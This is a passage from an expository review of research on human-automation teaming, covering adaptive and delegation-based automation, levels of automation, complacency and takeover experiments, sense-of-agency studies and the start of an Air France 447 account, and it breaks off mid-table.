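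The group then built CAMA, a version for military transport aircraft. In *The Crew Assistant Military Aircraft CAMA*, Lenz and Onken justify it by arguing that future cockpits would offer pilots more information and more automated functions, while human mental capacity would stay the same. An assistant could relieve this overload by selecting what matters. But it would also be one more automated function to understand, and if it guessed the pilot's intentions wrong, it could hide information the pilot needed.

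### Adaptive automation and the power to delegate

An associate that decides when to help is a form of adaptive automation. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) lists the ways such a system can decide. It can react to events, such as the appearance of a missile. It can measure the operator's performance, or physical signs of effort such as heart rate. It can use a model that predicts when operators in general will struggle, or combine several of these methods. Event-based rules are easy to plan but don't account for how well a particular operator is coping.

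Some experiments found clear benefits. In one that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe, Hilburn and colleagues gave military air traffic controllers a computer aid that worked out efficient descent paths. The controllers' pupils and heart rates indicated less strain when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was on all the time. An aid takes effort to consult, and the controllers did not need it in light traffic.

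In another experiment, participants supervised a simulated drone and a ground robot while answering radio messages. They identified targets in the drone's camera view, rerouted the robot when obstacles blocked it, and watched a map for changes to its icons. In the adaptive condition, the computer took over target identification only if a participant had noticed fewer than half of the map changes. With this help, participants noticed more changes and had better situation awareness than when they worked manually. They also noticed more changes than participants whose help arrived at a preset time.

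The measure behind this success may be hard to use elsewhere. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo warn that performance measures can take tens of seconds to many minutes to reveal a problem, by which time a battle may have changed. Physical signals respond faster, but nobody had shown that they were reliable in rough field conditions.

Billings, whose principles put the pilot in command, and David Woods raised the main objection to adaptive systems. In 1994 they warned that a pilot might not be able to predict a system that changes its own behaviour. An adaptive system also decides who does what, which had been the operator's decision. A captain who hands the radio to a first officer knows that this has happened and why, and can take it back. If a computer reassigns the radio because the captain's pulse has risen, the captain loses some agency even if the new division of work is good. The captain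 may also lose track of who is doing what, which would repeat earlier crews' confusion about modes. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo note that several simulation studies found no such loss of awareness, but they do not assume that the finding would hold in practice.

In adaptable automation, the operator decides which tasks to hand over, but deciding takes attention, which is scarce when the operator most needs help. For the first field systems, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend a compromise in which the computer proposes that automation take over a task, then either waits for permission or goes ahead unless the operator objects. They make an exception for emergency responses that protect the crew, where waiting could be fatal. The compromise applies levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale to the choice of who does the work.

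### How an operator calls a play

Christopher Miller, who had worked on the Army's associate, and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman tried to make adaptable automation less laborious. *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007) starts from how people delegate to other people. A supervisor can give a trusted subordinate only a goal on a busy day, and spell out every step when the stakes are high. Delegating to a machine in this way requires a model of the work that the person and the machine share, in which large tasks break down into smaller ones.

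The playbook approach to delegation takes its design from sports teams. A coach who calls a play by name gives several players their roles in a word or two, and the players adjust the details on the field. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) applied the idea to settings in which one or a few people control several vehicles. NASA's teaming researchers later adopted plays for airliners.

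An operator can delegate in five ways and can combine them. The examples in the table are invented and concern three drones searching for a missing truck.

| What the operator specifies | Example | What the machine must do |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Find the truck | Achieve it, or report that it cannot |
| A plan | Search the valley from north to south | Follow the plan, or report that it cannot |
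| Something to include | Photograph the bridge on the way | Build it into the plan |
| Something to avoid | Do not fly over the village | Stay within the limit, or report a conflict |
| A priority | Speed matters more than fuel | Choose between options accordingly |

To start the search, the operator calls a play named "valley search". Planning software checks whether the drones have the fuel and sensors for it and fills in whatever the operator has left open, such as the spacing between flight paths. If the play is not feasible, the software reports why before any drone takes off. An operator in a hurry can approve the finished plan at once.

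An operator with more time can change part of the play, for example by sending the second drone to the bridge first and letting the software replan the other two around that choice. The operator decides how much detail to specify, and can steer one drone by hand while the others continue the play.

During the flight, the display reports progress in terms of the play, showing which part of the valley each drone has covered and where it has departed from the plan. The software handles small disturbances, such as a headwind, within the limits the operator set. When it can no longer meet an instruction, it alerts the operator, who can revise the play, call another or take manual control.

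Miller and Parasuraman describe this arrangement as a trade-off among competence, workload and unpredictability. Competence is the ability of the human and machine together to do the right thing across the situations they meet. Workload is the operator's effort, and unpredictability is the operator's uncertainty about what the machine will do. Suppose a safe search requires 20 decisions. If the operator makes 18 of them, the workload is high and few surprises are possible. If the machine makes 18 instead, the operator has little to do but cannot be sure how each decision will turn out. The operator and machine could also skip half the decisions, which would reduce both workload and unpredictability but make the search worse.

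A better design can reduce both workload and unpredictability. A well-named play does this because two words convey a plan the operator already knows. But workload and unpredictability have no common unit, so a designer can use the trade-off to predict which way each will move, not to find the best balance between them.

Like other prepared plans, plays may also fail to cover a situation. The operator must then build a new play from smaller pieces or take manual control, and may be out of practice after months of calling plays, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

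### The RoboFlag experiments

The best early test of plays used a computer game. In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) had people command up to eight simulated robots in RoboFlag, a version of capture the flag, against a team of equal size. Participants could send a robot to a point on the field (waypoint control) or call plays such as circling to defend or patrolling a border.

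In the first experiment, participants won more often and finished faster with the delegation interface when they could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, participants did best when they could mix plays with waypoint control, although they reported slightly higher workload. An operator who noticed that a play was going wrong could take manual control of one robot without cancelling the rest.

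The third experiment tested how much flexibility was useful. Furukawa, who took part in the research, describes its eight interfaces in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*. They varied in how detailed a command was: a waypoint, a play, or a "superplay" that coordinated several robots in attack, defence or a mixture of the two. They also varied in whether a command went to one robot, all of them or a group the operator chose. Four interfaces were rigid, three fixed the kind of command but let the operator choose the robots, and one left both choices open.

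Participants did better with the flexible interfaces when each side had four robots, but not when each side had eight. They reported more workload with eight robots than with four, and more with waypoints alone than with interfaces that offered plays. The plays themselves therefore seem to have saved effort, but Parasuraman's group suspected that with eight robots, choosing among so many options took as much effort as the plays saved.

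Furukawa tested this explanation by simulating an operator's mental work, with 1,000 runs for each interface at each team size. The simulated workload mostly resembled the participants' ratings, and it was high for the fully flexible interface with eight robots. But the simulated workload was bound to be higher in that condition, because Furukawa had assumed that operators would generally need to step in twice as often with eight robots as with four, and that having more options would lengthen each decision. The simulation therefore shows only that the explanation is consistent with the data, and other explanations could be too. For example, eight robots might have been too many for anyone to follow with any interface.

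The RoboFlag results support the third HAT claim, that a changeable division of work is better than a fixed one, when the opponent is unpredictable and the operator has time to choose. They do not show whether adaptive or adaptable automation is better, because no computer in the game reassigned tasks on its own. Two years later, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo still described the evidence for delegation as preliminary and called for tests under high workload and stress.

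### How many vehicles one person can run

In 2003, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed an estimate of how many robots one operator can manage, which they called fan-out. The estimate uses neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to get it working well again.

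A robot that can manage for 60 seconds alone and then needs 15 seconds of attention takes up 15 of every 75 seconds, or 20% of the operator's time. Five such robots take up all of it. In general, the number of robots is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

which here gives 60 / 15 + 1 = 5. The extra one is the robot that the operator is attending to while the others run alone.

Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich, in *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, developed the approach by measuring how a robot's performance declines with neglect and how efficiently an interface lets the operator restore it. They used these measurements to predict a team's performance and checked the predictions against a mission in which one user guided three robots to explore and find goals.

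Fan-out may help explain why flexibility stopped helping in RoboFlag. Suppose a play doubles neglect time from 60 to 120 seconds, but choosing and adjusting it also doubles interaction time from 15 to 30. Fan-out is still five (120 / 30 + 1). Plays let a person run more vehicles only if they lengthen neglect time by a larger factor than interaction time, or let one interaction serve several vehicles.

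The figure is a generous upper limit. In the example, an operator with five drones is busy every second and cannot answer the radio. Two drones will also sometimes need attention at once, and one will have to wait. The operator also needs time to remember what each drone was doing. If that takes 10 seconds, each interaction lasts 25 seconds and fan-out falls to 3.4, which in practice means three drones. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008) added such waiting times to a simulation of identical, independent drones. The predicted capacity fell by up to 67%, and the largest delays occurred when operators lost situation awareness and did not notice that a drone needed attention.

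Neglect time also depends on the standard of work required. A commander who accepts blurred photographs can leave each drone alone for longer, and so will calculate a higher fan-out for the same machines. The formula also holds only if the operator has nothing else to do. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report early results in which soldiers' ordinary duties, such as radio communication and local security, severely limited their ability to supervise even one unmanned vehicle.

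Despite these limits, fan-out makes the claim about overload testable. A researcher can measure the two times with one vehicle, predict how many vehicles an operator can run, and check whether performance collapses near that number. No comparable formula existed for too little control. A drone that needs ten seconds of attention an hour has a very high fan-out, but its operator may be asleep when it needs attention.

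### What makes a machine a team player

By the fan-out measure, the less attention a machine needs, the better. Researchers who studied teamwork objected that people and machines cannot work together without some of this attention. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues set out what people in a team rely on and asked whether a machine could provide it.

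They began with four basic requirements:

- The members of the team have an agreement, usually unspoken, to work towards shared goals and to warn the others if they can no longer do so. Klein and colleagues called this a "Basic Compact".
- Each member can predict what the others will do well enough to plan around it.
- Each member can redirect the others when conditions or priorities change.
- The members maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that they share, and repair it when they notice a misunderstanding.

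The remaining challenges follow from these. The machine should reveal its status and intentions, interpret those of its partners, take part when they renegotiate goals, and direct their attention without overwhelming them. All members should help limit the effort that coordination takes. By these standards, the Nagoya autopilot was a poor team member because the crew could neither predict nor redirect it.

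Klein and colleagues presented these as research problems and did not claim that any existing machine had solved them. They also saw that the problems could conflict, since a machine that adapts more cleverly can be harder to predict. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that openness is limited too, because automation cannot save mental effort if the operator has to know everything it is doing and why. Delegation helps determine what the automation should report. The operator who called the valley search needs to hear that a drone cannot reach the northern end, because this contradicts an instruction, but does not need a report of every correction for wind.

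### Designing for interdependence

Jeffrey Bradshaw, who co-wrote the 2004 article, and Matthew Johnson took the argument further. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, which they wrote with colleagues, discusses function allocation, supervisory control, adaptive automation and several related approaches, and argues that designers should make interdependence central instead. People and machines are interdependent when one needs, or could benefit from, something from the other. The group called its method coactive design.

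They objected to levels of automation because a single number leaves out important differences between systems. Two systems at level 4 can recommend different things, for different tasks, with different chances of being wrong. A higher level is not always an improvement, and the right level for one task depends on how the other tasks are going. A machine may also need help with one small part of a job that it otherwise does alone. A designer who aims for a higher level is likely to treat that need as a defect to remove, and provide no good way for the human to help. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, also recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy.

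In coactive design, the designer breaks a job into small parts and asks how well one party can do each part alone, whether the other could help, and whether that help would be essential or merely useful. The designer then works out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other for that help to work.

In the invented diversion, a designer using the ten-level scale would ask whether the computer should recommend an airport or fly to it unless the captain objects. A designer using coactive design would notice that the computer calculates fuel well but lacks the information the captain hears on voice radio. The designer would then give the captain a quick way to mark a runway as blocked, after which the computer would recalculate. This would help at level 4, 5 or 6, and a designer who thought only about levels could easily miss it.

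Johnson and his colleagues used the method in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for robots in disaster settings. Their team won the simulated round in 2013 and came second in the physical trials that December. These results don't show how much the design method helped, because the teams differed in many other ways and talented programmers may have made the difference.

Levels of automation have survived these criticisms, with some justification. The model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 had already replaced the single number with a separate level for each of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. THAAD, an American missile defence system, is highly automated in the first three stages, while people largely control the last.

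These separate levels also help predict how much harm an aid's errors will do. In a battlefield simulation that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe, Rovira and colleagues gave participants either organised information about possible engagements or recommendations about which to choose. Correct recommendations improved accuracy more than information did, but wrong ones reduced it sharply, whether the computer had ranked all the options, listed three or named one. Participants who received only information had no comparable drop in accuracy. Wrong recommendations did more harm when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time, probably because participants had less reason to check the more reliable aid. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that designers can automate information heavily but should keep decision automation moderate unless it is almost perfectly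 reliable.

The two approaches are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Miller's *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* treats a level as a label for a range of similar relationships between human and machine, and he and Parasuraman later describe it as a pattern of roles and permissions attached to tasks. A designer can analyze interdependence to find out what the captain and the computer need from each other, but someone must still decide whether the aircraft turns before or after the captain agrees. The ten-level scale describes that choice more exactly than the language of teamwork does.

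## Experiments on how much control to leave the operator, 1993–2023

A designer deciding whether the aircraft should turn before or after the captain agrees needs to know the drawbacks of each choice. Bainbridge had given no estimate of how badly people take over from a machine they have only watched. Experiments in the 1970s and early 1980s had already found drawbacks when people worked with automation instead of by hand, but had not compared different amounts of automation. Such comparisons became more common from the early 1990s. Psychologists gave people automation that worked for a while and then failed, and recorded who noticed the failure and how well they took over.

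### Who notices a failure

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether people stop checking a machine that behaves the same way for a long time. Across two experiments, forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer, steering by hand and managing the fuel while software looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. Participants were supposed to catch any malfunctions the software missed. In one condition, the software caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low, through four 30-minute sessions. In the other, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

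After about 20 minutes, participants whose software had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching what it missed than participants whose software varied in reliability. Wiener and Curry had suspected that moderately reliable equipment would be the most dangerous. This result suggests that consistency matters too, since people checked less when they had no reason to revise their opinion of the machine.

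Participants who had nothing to do except monitor the systems caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the software was. This fits poorly with the simple version of Bainbridge's argument, in which people cannot keep watch for long. Participants monitored well for the length of a session unless they had other work. "Complacency" may be an unfair name for this, since someone with three tasks has good reason to look less often at the one a machine handles.

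Designers usually install automation so that people can do other things. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research for the US Air Force, describes a "multitasking effect", in which automation frees people's attention and they turn it to something other than the automation. This effect connects two HAT claims that looked separate, because an operator can have too much to do overall and, for that reason, be too little involved in the part that the machine is doing.

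Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. The review also found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow a faulty aid or to miss whatever it does not report. This bias affected teams as well as individuals.

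### Taking over after a failure

An operator who notices a failure then has to do the machine's job. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied this with a navigation task. Participants made decisions with the help of an expert system, software that applies rules taken from human experts, until it failed. Endsley and Kiris varied how much control participants had while the system was working.

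Participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide once they had to work without the system's help. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris considered lost skill, complacency and poorer feedback from the system, among other explanations, but their results pointed mainly to a shift from active to passive thinking. Planning a route requires comparing distances and hazards, and the planner remembers some of that comparison, whereas someone who reads a recommended route may remember only the recommendation.

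This experiment comes close to testing the first HAT claim, because it compares people who had made different shares of the decisions themselves before the automation failed. Participants' reported workload did not vary consistently with the amount of automation, so overload is unlikely to explain the slow decisions. Intermediate levels of automation best preserved both awareness and performance after the failure.

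Slowness is a limited measure of harm, though, because a few extra seconds hardly matter on a long ocean crossing but may be all the time available near the ground. The experiment changed the level of control and observed the rest, so the explanation that passive thinking lowers awareness, which then slows decisions, is also partly an inference. The National Academies concluded from later research that intermediate levels of automation give operators better awareness than full automation does, but generally not enough to overcome the problem of being out of the loop.

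### Eighteen experiments combined

Individual experiments of this kind were small and disagreed with one another. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more at a given stage of the work or took over a later stage. For example, a program that chooses a treatment for a patient is more automated than one that only interprets the symptoms. This rule could not rank a system that did a lot at an early stage against one that did a little at a late stage, but none of the 18 experiments made that comparison.

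They measured each experiment's result with Kendall's tau, a correlation that depends only on order. It is based on comparing every pair of conditions to see whether the one with more automation also had the higher score. Tau is +1 if it always did and −1 if it always had the lower score. For example, an experiment with three conditions has three pairs. If performance is higher with more automation in two pairs and lower in the third, tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33.

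| Measure | Experiments | Average tau as automation increases |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the automated task, in routine operation | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on that task after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on a second task, in routine operation | 8 | +0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to improve routine work but leave people less aware and less able to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting an action. In the invented diversion, the computer would do this if it went from working out the fuel needed for each airport to recommending one. Rovira's battlefield simulation had shown a similar difference between organising information and making recommendations.

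The result for routine work is firmer than the result for failures. It is also less surprising, since, as Onnasch and colleagues point out, nobody would put automation into use if it did not normally help. The result for failures comes from nine experiments, half of the total. Takeovers were worse with more automation in five of them, showed practically no relation to it in three, and tended to be better in one. Endsley and Kiris's experiment was among the clearest, with a tau of −0.84 for both takeover performance and situation awareness.

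Tau also doesn't measure how large a change in performance is, so a takeover that is one second slower could count the same as one that destroys the aircraft. The meta-analysis gives a designer reason to expect both a gain and a loss from further automation, but it can't be used to judge whether the gain is worth the loss.

### When extra automation pays

That depends on how often the machine fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a further step of automation saves an operator 2 minutes each time it works (G, for gain). Each time it fails, it costs the operator 98 minutes (L, for loss), because they have to work out what happened and repair it. If the automation fails in a share p of tasks, the average saving per task is

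(1 − p) × G − p × L

which is above zero only while

p < G / (G + L)

With these numbers the limit is 2 / (2 + 98), or 2%. At that rate, the 98 successes in 100 tasks save a total of 196 minutes, and the two failures lose the same amount.

If the operator has lost some skill after months of watching the machine, so that a failure now loses 198 minutes, the limit falls to 2 / (2 + 198), or 1%. A machine that fails in 1.5% of tasks was worth having while the operator was in practice, but it no longer is.

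The same calculation shows how practice can save time. If the machine fails in 1% of tasks, and doing every tenth task by hand keeps the time lost to a failure at 98 minutes, the operator still saves 90 minutes over 100 tasks, despite doing ten of them without help. An operator who never practises, and who loses 198 minutes to a failure, saves nothing. Bainbridge had recommended a short period of manual control in each shift for this reason, and some evidence now supports her advice. The National Academies cite studies in which mixing manual periods into automated work reduced workload and helped people keep their skills.

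The RoboFlag experiments left open whether the operator or the system should decide when manual periods occur. Gloria Calhoun's 2021 review compared adaptive automation, in which the system decides, with adaptable automation, in which the operator does. The few available comparisons generally favoured adaptable automation on workload, performance and preference.

Improving the machine may not help as much as its designer expects. Endsley has described what she calls the automation conundrum: the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its operators are to know what is going on and to be able to take over. In the formula, lowering p can raise L. If a designer halves the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, but the cost of each failure rises from 98 minutes to 398, the whole benefit disappears. (These numbers are invented too, and nothing guarantees that L would rise so steeply.)

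Minutes are a better unit for comparing gains and losses in a warehouse than in an airliner, where a designer may have to weigh fuel savings against lives. No experiment can supply a rate of exchange between the two. G is also easier to measure than p and L, because a few days of normal work will give a fair estimate of G, while p and L depend on failures that may not occur for years.

### Do the results hold for professionals?

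Most of the people in these experiments were students who had learned the task shortly beforehand. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that such results are weak evidence about complex workplaces. By their count, only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students. Two of the four used military personnel, but one task was outside their expertise and the other, a futuristic task, only partly overlapped with it. Of the remaining two experiments, one used air traffic controllers and the other used airline pilots.

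Jamieson and Skraaning added a fifth experiment, their own. Licensed nuclear power plant operators worked through complex scenarios in a full simulator of a control room, with four levels of automation for their procedures. More automation made no difference to their performance or workload. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, and the effect was large, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. (One possible reason is that a computer working through a procedure in front of the crew also shows them the state of the plant.)

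In the five experiments, more automation improved routine performance for the pilots, made it worse in one of the military experiments and had no effect in the other three. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels of automation may predict behaviour in simple settings, but they doubt that more detailed models will make the levels predictive in complex settings. In their view, complex settings are different in kind and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from laboratory tasks.

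The objection is a good one, but it is narrower than it first appears. The central question is how professionals perform when automation fails, and Jamieson and Skraaning list a result on that for only one of the five experiments. That experiment, with air traffic controllers, found no effect of the degree of automation. Their own results for the nuclear operators cover routine performance, workload and awareness, so they do not show how well those operators would have taken over from failed automation.

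A result of "no effect" is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Jamieson and Skraaning used the meta-analysis's ranking method, which counts two conditions as equal unless the difference between them is statistically significant. Professionals are hard to recruit, so samples tend to be small, and small samples often miss real differences. But this problem doesn't undermine the finding that the nuclear operators had better awareness, because that difference was significant.

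Jamieson and Skraaning were responding to David Kaber, who had helped develop the levels. Kaber accepted that individual experiments had produced inconsistent findings, but he defended the framework as convenient and did not want to discard it without a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the lack of an alternative is a poor reason to trust a model that predicts badly. They also reported that several airlines had written policies around fixed levels and then abandoned them, because pilots use the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer in many combinations that cannot be ranked on a single scale.

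In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the trade-off model he had helped build and argued that simpler and more elaborate versions of it could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. The National Academies sided with the framework's defenders, citing Kaber and Endsley's arguments that levels give "semi-autonomous" an exact meaning, that they can change during a task, and that every designer has to choose one, whether or not they call it a level. These are sensible answers to the charge that levels are useless, but the field still lacks experiments in which professionals at several levels of automation face a serious, unexpected failure.

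### Measuring the feeling of control

While the studies described so far varied how much control people had, others have measured their sense of agency, which is how much control they felt they had. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people, but they may give the answer they think is expected. Wen, Kuroki and Asama note in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (2019) that participants who can see that conditions differ tend to rate them differently, even if they feel much the same in all of them.

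Intentional binding is a less direct measure. When people press a key and hear a tone a moment later, they judge the press to have happened slightly later than it did and the tone slightly earlier, so the gap seems shorter. The effect disappears if the movement is involuntary, so psychologists treat a shortened gap as a sign that a person feels responsible for the result.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this measure in an aircraft task. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none of them with particular expertise in flying, supervised an aircraft on a screen. From time to time another aircraft appeared on its path, and somebody or something had to change its heading. There were four levels of automation:

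- The participant chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it.
- The computer chose the heading, and the participant set and engaged it.
- The computer chose and set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
- The computer did everything, and the participant watched.

A message then reported whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. It came 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the command, and participants estimated the delay. They did this nine times at each level and then rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

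The more the computer did, the longer the delay seemed and the lower the ratings fell. The correlation between each person's delay estimates and ratings averaged −0.84, although a correlation over only four points can easily be strong. At the shortest delay, automation had no significant effect on the estimates.

The results from the fully automatic level are the hardest to interpret because participants pressed nothing, so they judged the time between a light and a message instead of between their own action and its result. The other three levels are better evidence because they all ended with the same press of the same button. At these levels, the delay seemed longer to participants when the computer had made the earlier decisions, so pressing "engage" on the computer's plan did not feel the same as carrying out their own. This matters for any system that relies on a click to keep the operator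 in charge.

### Feeling in control without being in control

Later experiments found that the sense of agency does not simply shrink as automation grows. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021), people used a joystick to follow a moving target on a screen while the computer secretly reduced their errors by a set percentage. At 90% automation, a participant whose own aim was 100 pixels off saw the cursor only 10 pixels off. At 100%, the cursor followed the target perfectly, whatever the participant did.

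In each of two experiments, 30 participants rated their control and their performance on seven-point scales. They felt more in control with 33% automation than with none. At 80%, 85% and 90%, they felt about as much in control as when they did everything themselves. They felt less in control than that only at 95% and at full automation, while their ratings of their own performance generally kept rising as automation increased.

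Ueda and colleagues conclude that a small contribution may be enough to maintain the sense of agency while the machine provides most of the performance, and they suggest that this could help keep operators in the loop. But as the help increased, participants' own movements drifted further from the target, and they could not see this directly because the screen showed only the corrected cursor. If the computer had stopped helping at 90%, people who felt fully in control would suddenly have been steering badly, though the experiment did not test such a failure.

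Berberian's participants could see that the computer was making the decisions, while Ueda's were steering continuously and did not know they had help. This knowledge may matter less than one would expect, since Ueda and colleagues cite an experiment in which assistance strengthened the sense of agency even in people who knew about it from the start. The task probably matters too, because someone who constantly moves a joystick can claim credit more easily than someone who occasionally approves a heading.

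Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, tested the effect of help that is often wrong. They analysed results from 34 people who steered away from a cloud of moving dots by pressing a left or right arrow. In some trials participants chose the direction, and in others they had to accept the computer's choice. The computer's reliability was low, medium or high, and in half of the trials it displayed its confidence level. A sound followed each press, and participants estimated the delay between the two.

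With the least reliable computer, people perceived the delay as 159 milliseconds shorter than it really was, compared with 127 milliseconds for the most reliable one. This is usually taken to mean that they felt most in control with the least reliable computer. They were also least accurate with it. When they chose for themselves, they were right 78% of the time, compared with 83% with the most reliable computer. The difference in perceived delay appeared only when the computer displayed its confidence.

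Oddly, in the trials without a confidence display, the delay seemed shorter when the computer had made the choice than when the participant had. If a shortened delay measures felt control, these people felt more in control of decisions they had not made. Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that the measure partly reflects how much effort people think a task needs, which would explain why an unreliable assistant strengthens the effect. That is plausible, but it would mean that the measure is not a simple gauge of control. Wen and colleagues had already noted that the measure agrees with people's own ratings in some experiments but not in others.

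### Does a weaker feeling make operators worse?

If it did, designers could test a cockpit by asking whether its pilots felt in charge. Wen and colleagues suggest that drivers who lose the sense of agency may stop engaging with the road and rely too heavily on the automation. They mention a study in which a monitoring system successfully reminded drivers to hold the wheel and watch the road, but some still failed to avoid an obstacle. Those drivers had lost something that couldn't be detected from where they put their hands and eyes, but the study doesn't identify it as a feeling of control.

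The experiments on agency do not settle how the sense of agency relates to performance. Berberian and colleagues left that question to future research. In Ueda and colleagues' experiments, participants' sense of agency held steady while their own tracking got worse. In the 2023 experiment, the strongest sign of agency occurred with the lowest accuracy. Vantrepotte and colleagues cite work by Le Goff and others in which a system that announced its intentions improved both the sense of agency and performance. However, announcements provide useful information, so they could improve performance even without affecting the sense of agency.

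To show that the feeling of control itself matters, researchers would have to change it while keeping the operator's powers, information and practice the same, and then make the automation fail. None of these studies did that. Raising operators' ratings of how much control they feel does not by itself make them safer. The case for HAT does not depend on such a result, however, because its first claim concerns real control, for which Endsley and Kiris's experiment is better evidence.

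### Too much and too little in one experiment

Most experiments examine only one side of the HAT argument. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, the 2022 drone study by Rebensky and colleagues, can be used to examine both, because its settings range from a heavy load on the operator to very little involvement. Each participant supervised four simulated drones that flew themselves along different routes, looking for friendly and enemy soldiers. At the end of each mission, the participant had to choose the route without enemies for a supply convoy. Forty-nine people completed the study, and the analysis covers 41 of them.

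The drones photographed possible targets in every setting. In the manual setting, participants classified each one themselves. In the advice setting, the software suggested a classification. In the consent setting, it filled one in and the participant confirmed or changed it. In the veto setting, the software classified and confirmed targets, and participants could correct its classifications afterward.

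| Setting | Targets correct | Workload (out of 100) | Wrong route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 of 41 |
| Advice | 85.0% | 60.8 | 0 of 41 |
| Consent | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 of 41 |
| Veto | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 of 41 |

The results support the claim about overload fairly well. Participants were less accurate, felt more stressed and reported more workload in the manual setting than in the consent and veto settings. Advice hardly helped, because participants still had to classify every target themselves. One found this time-consuming, and another, who still had to check the pictures, wrote that it felt like the manual setting. Operators short of time therefore benefited when the software did the routine step as well as suggesting it. Fan-out also has limited predictive value here, because the drones needed no steering and the operator's capacity depended mostly on how long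 each classification took.

The evidence on too little control is weaker and easier to miss. Overall accuracy was practically the same with consent and veto, but that score combines the human's work with the software's. By the study's figures, the software missed two of 26 targets in each mission and mislabelled two of the 24 it found, so a participant who did nothing in the veto setting would still have had 22 of 26 right, or 85%. A better test is whether people caught the software's mistakes. In the veto setting, they left the largest share of mislabelled targets uncorrected and found the fewest of the targets that the drones had missed. Some also disliked the role. One wrote, "I did not like not having any control and just reviewing". Sheridan had listed this loss of control as a source of alienation.

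Route choices followed the same pattern, with the fewest errors in the two middle settings, but the numbers are too small to be strong evidence. Even the largest difference, four wrong routes against none, could easily be due to chance. If the manual and advice settings were equally good, and four different people each made one error, all four errors would fall in the same setting one time in eight.

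Consent produced the best results overall, and participants also rated it the most effective. That fits the HAT view that operators do worse with either too much or too little control, at least for this task and these people, more than half of whom had never operated a drone. But the experiment was a weak test of the claim about too little control. Participants expected the software's mistakes, since they knew it would be wrong about one time in ten, and it never broke down completely. Each mission also lasted only five minutes, whereas the complacency that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured took about 20 minutes to appear.

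## Air France 447, automatic ground avoidance and the 737 MAX, 2009–2020

Experiments have seldom confronted professionals with a serious, unexpected failure. Accidents provide that evidence, and investigators can often reconstruct them second by second from flight recorders, although nobody can rerun an accident with a different crew. Three systems test the HAT claims about control in different ways. On Air France flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control of a flyable airliner, which they then stalled. In the F-16 fighter, a computer takes control from pilots who are about to hit the ground. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

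### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers needed 23 months to recover the flight recorders. The following account relies on the final report published in July 2012 by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau.

The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were flying through cloud at night. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. When the measured speeds stopped agreeing, the autopilot and the automatic thrust disconnected. The flight-control computers also switched to a backup mode without the hard limit that normally prevents an Airbus from stalling. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is too steep. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

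| Time after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The co-pilot on the right takes the controls and soon pulls the nose up |
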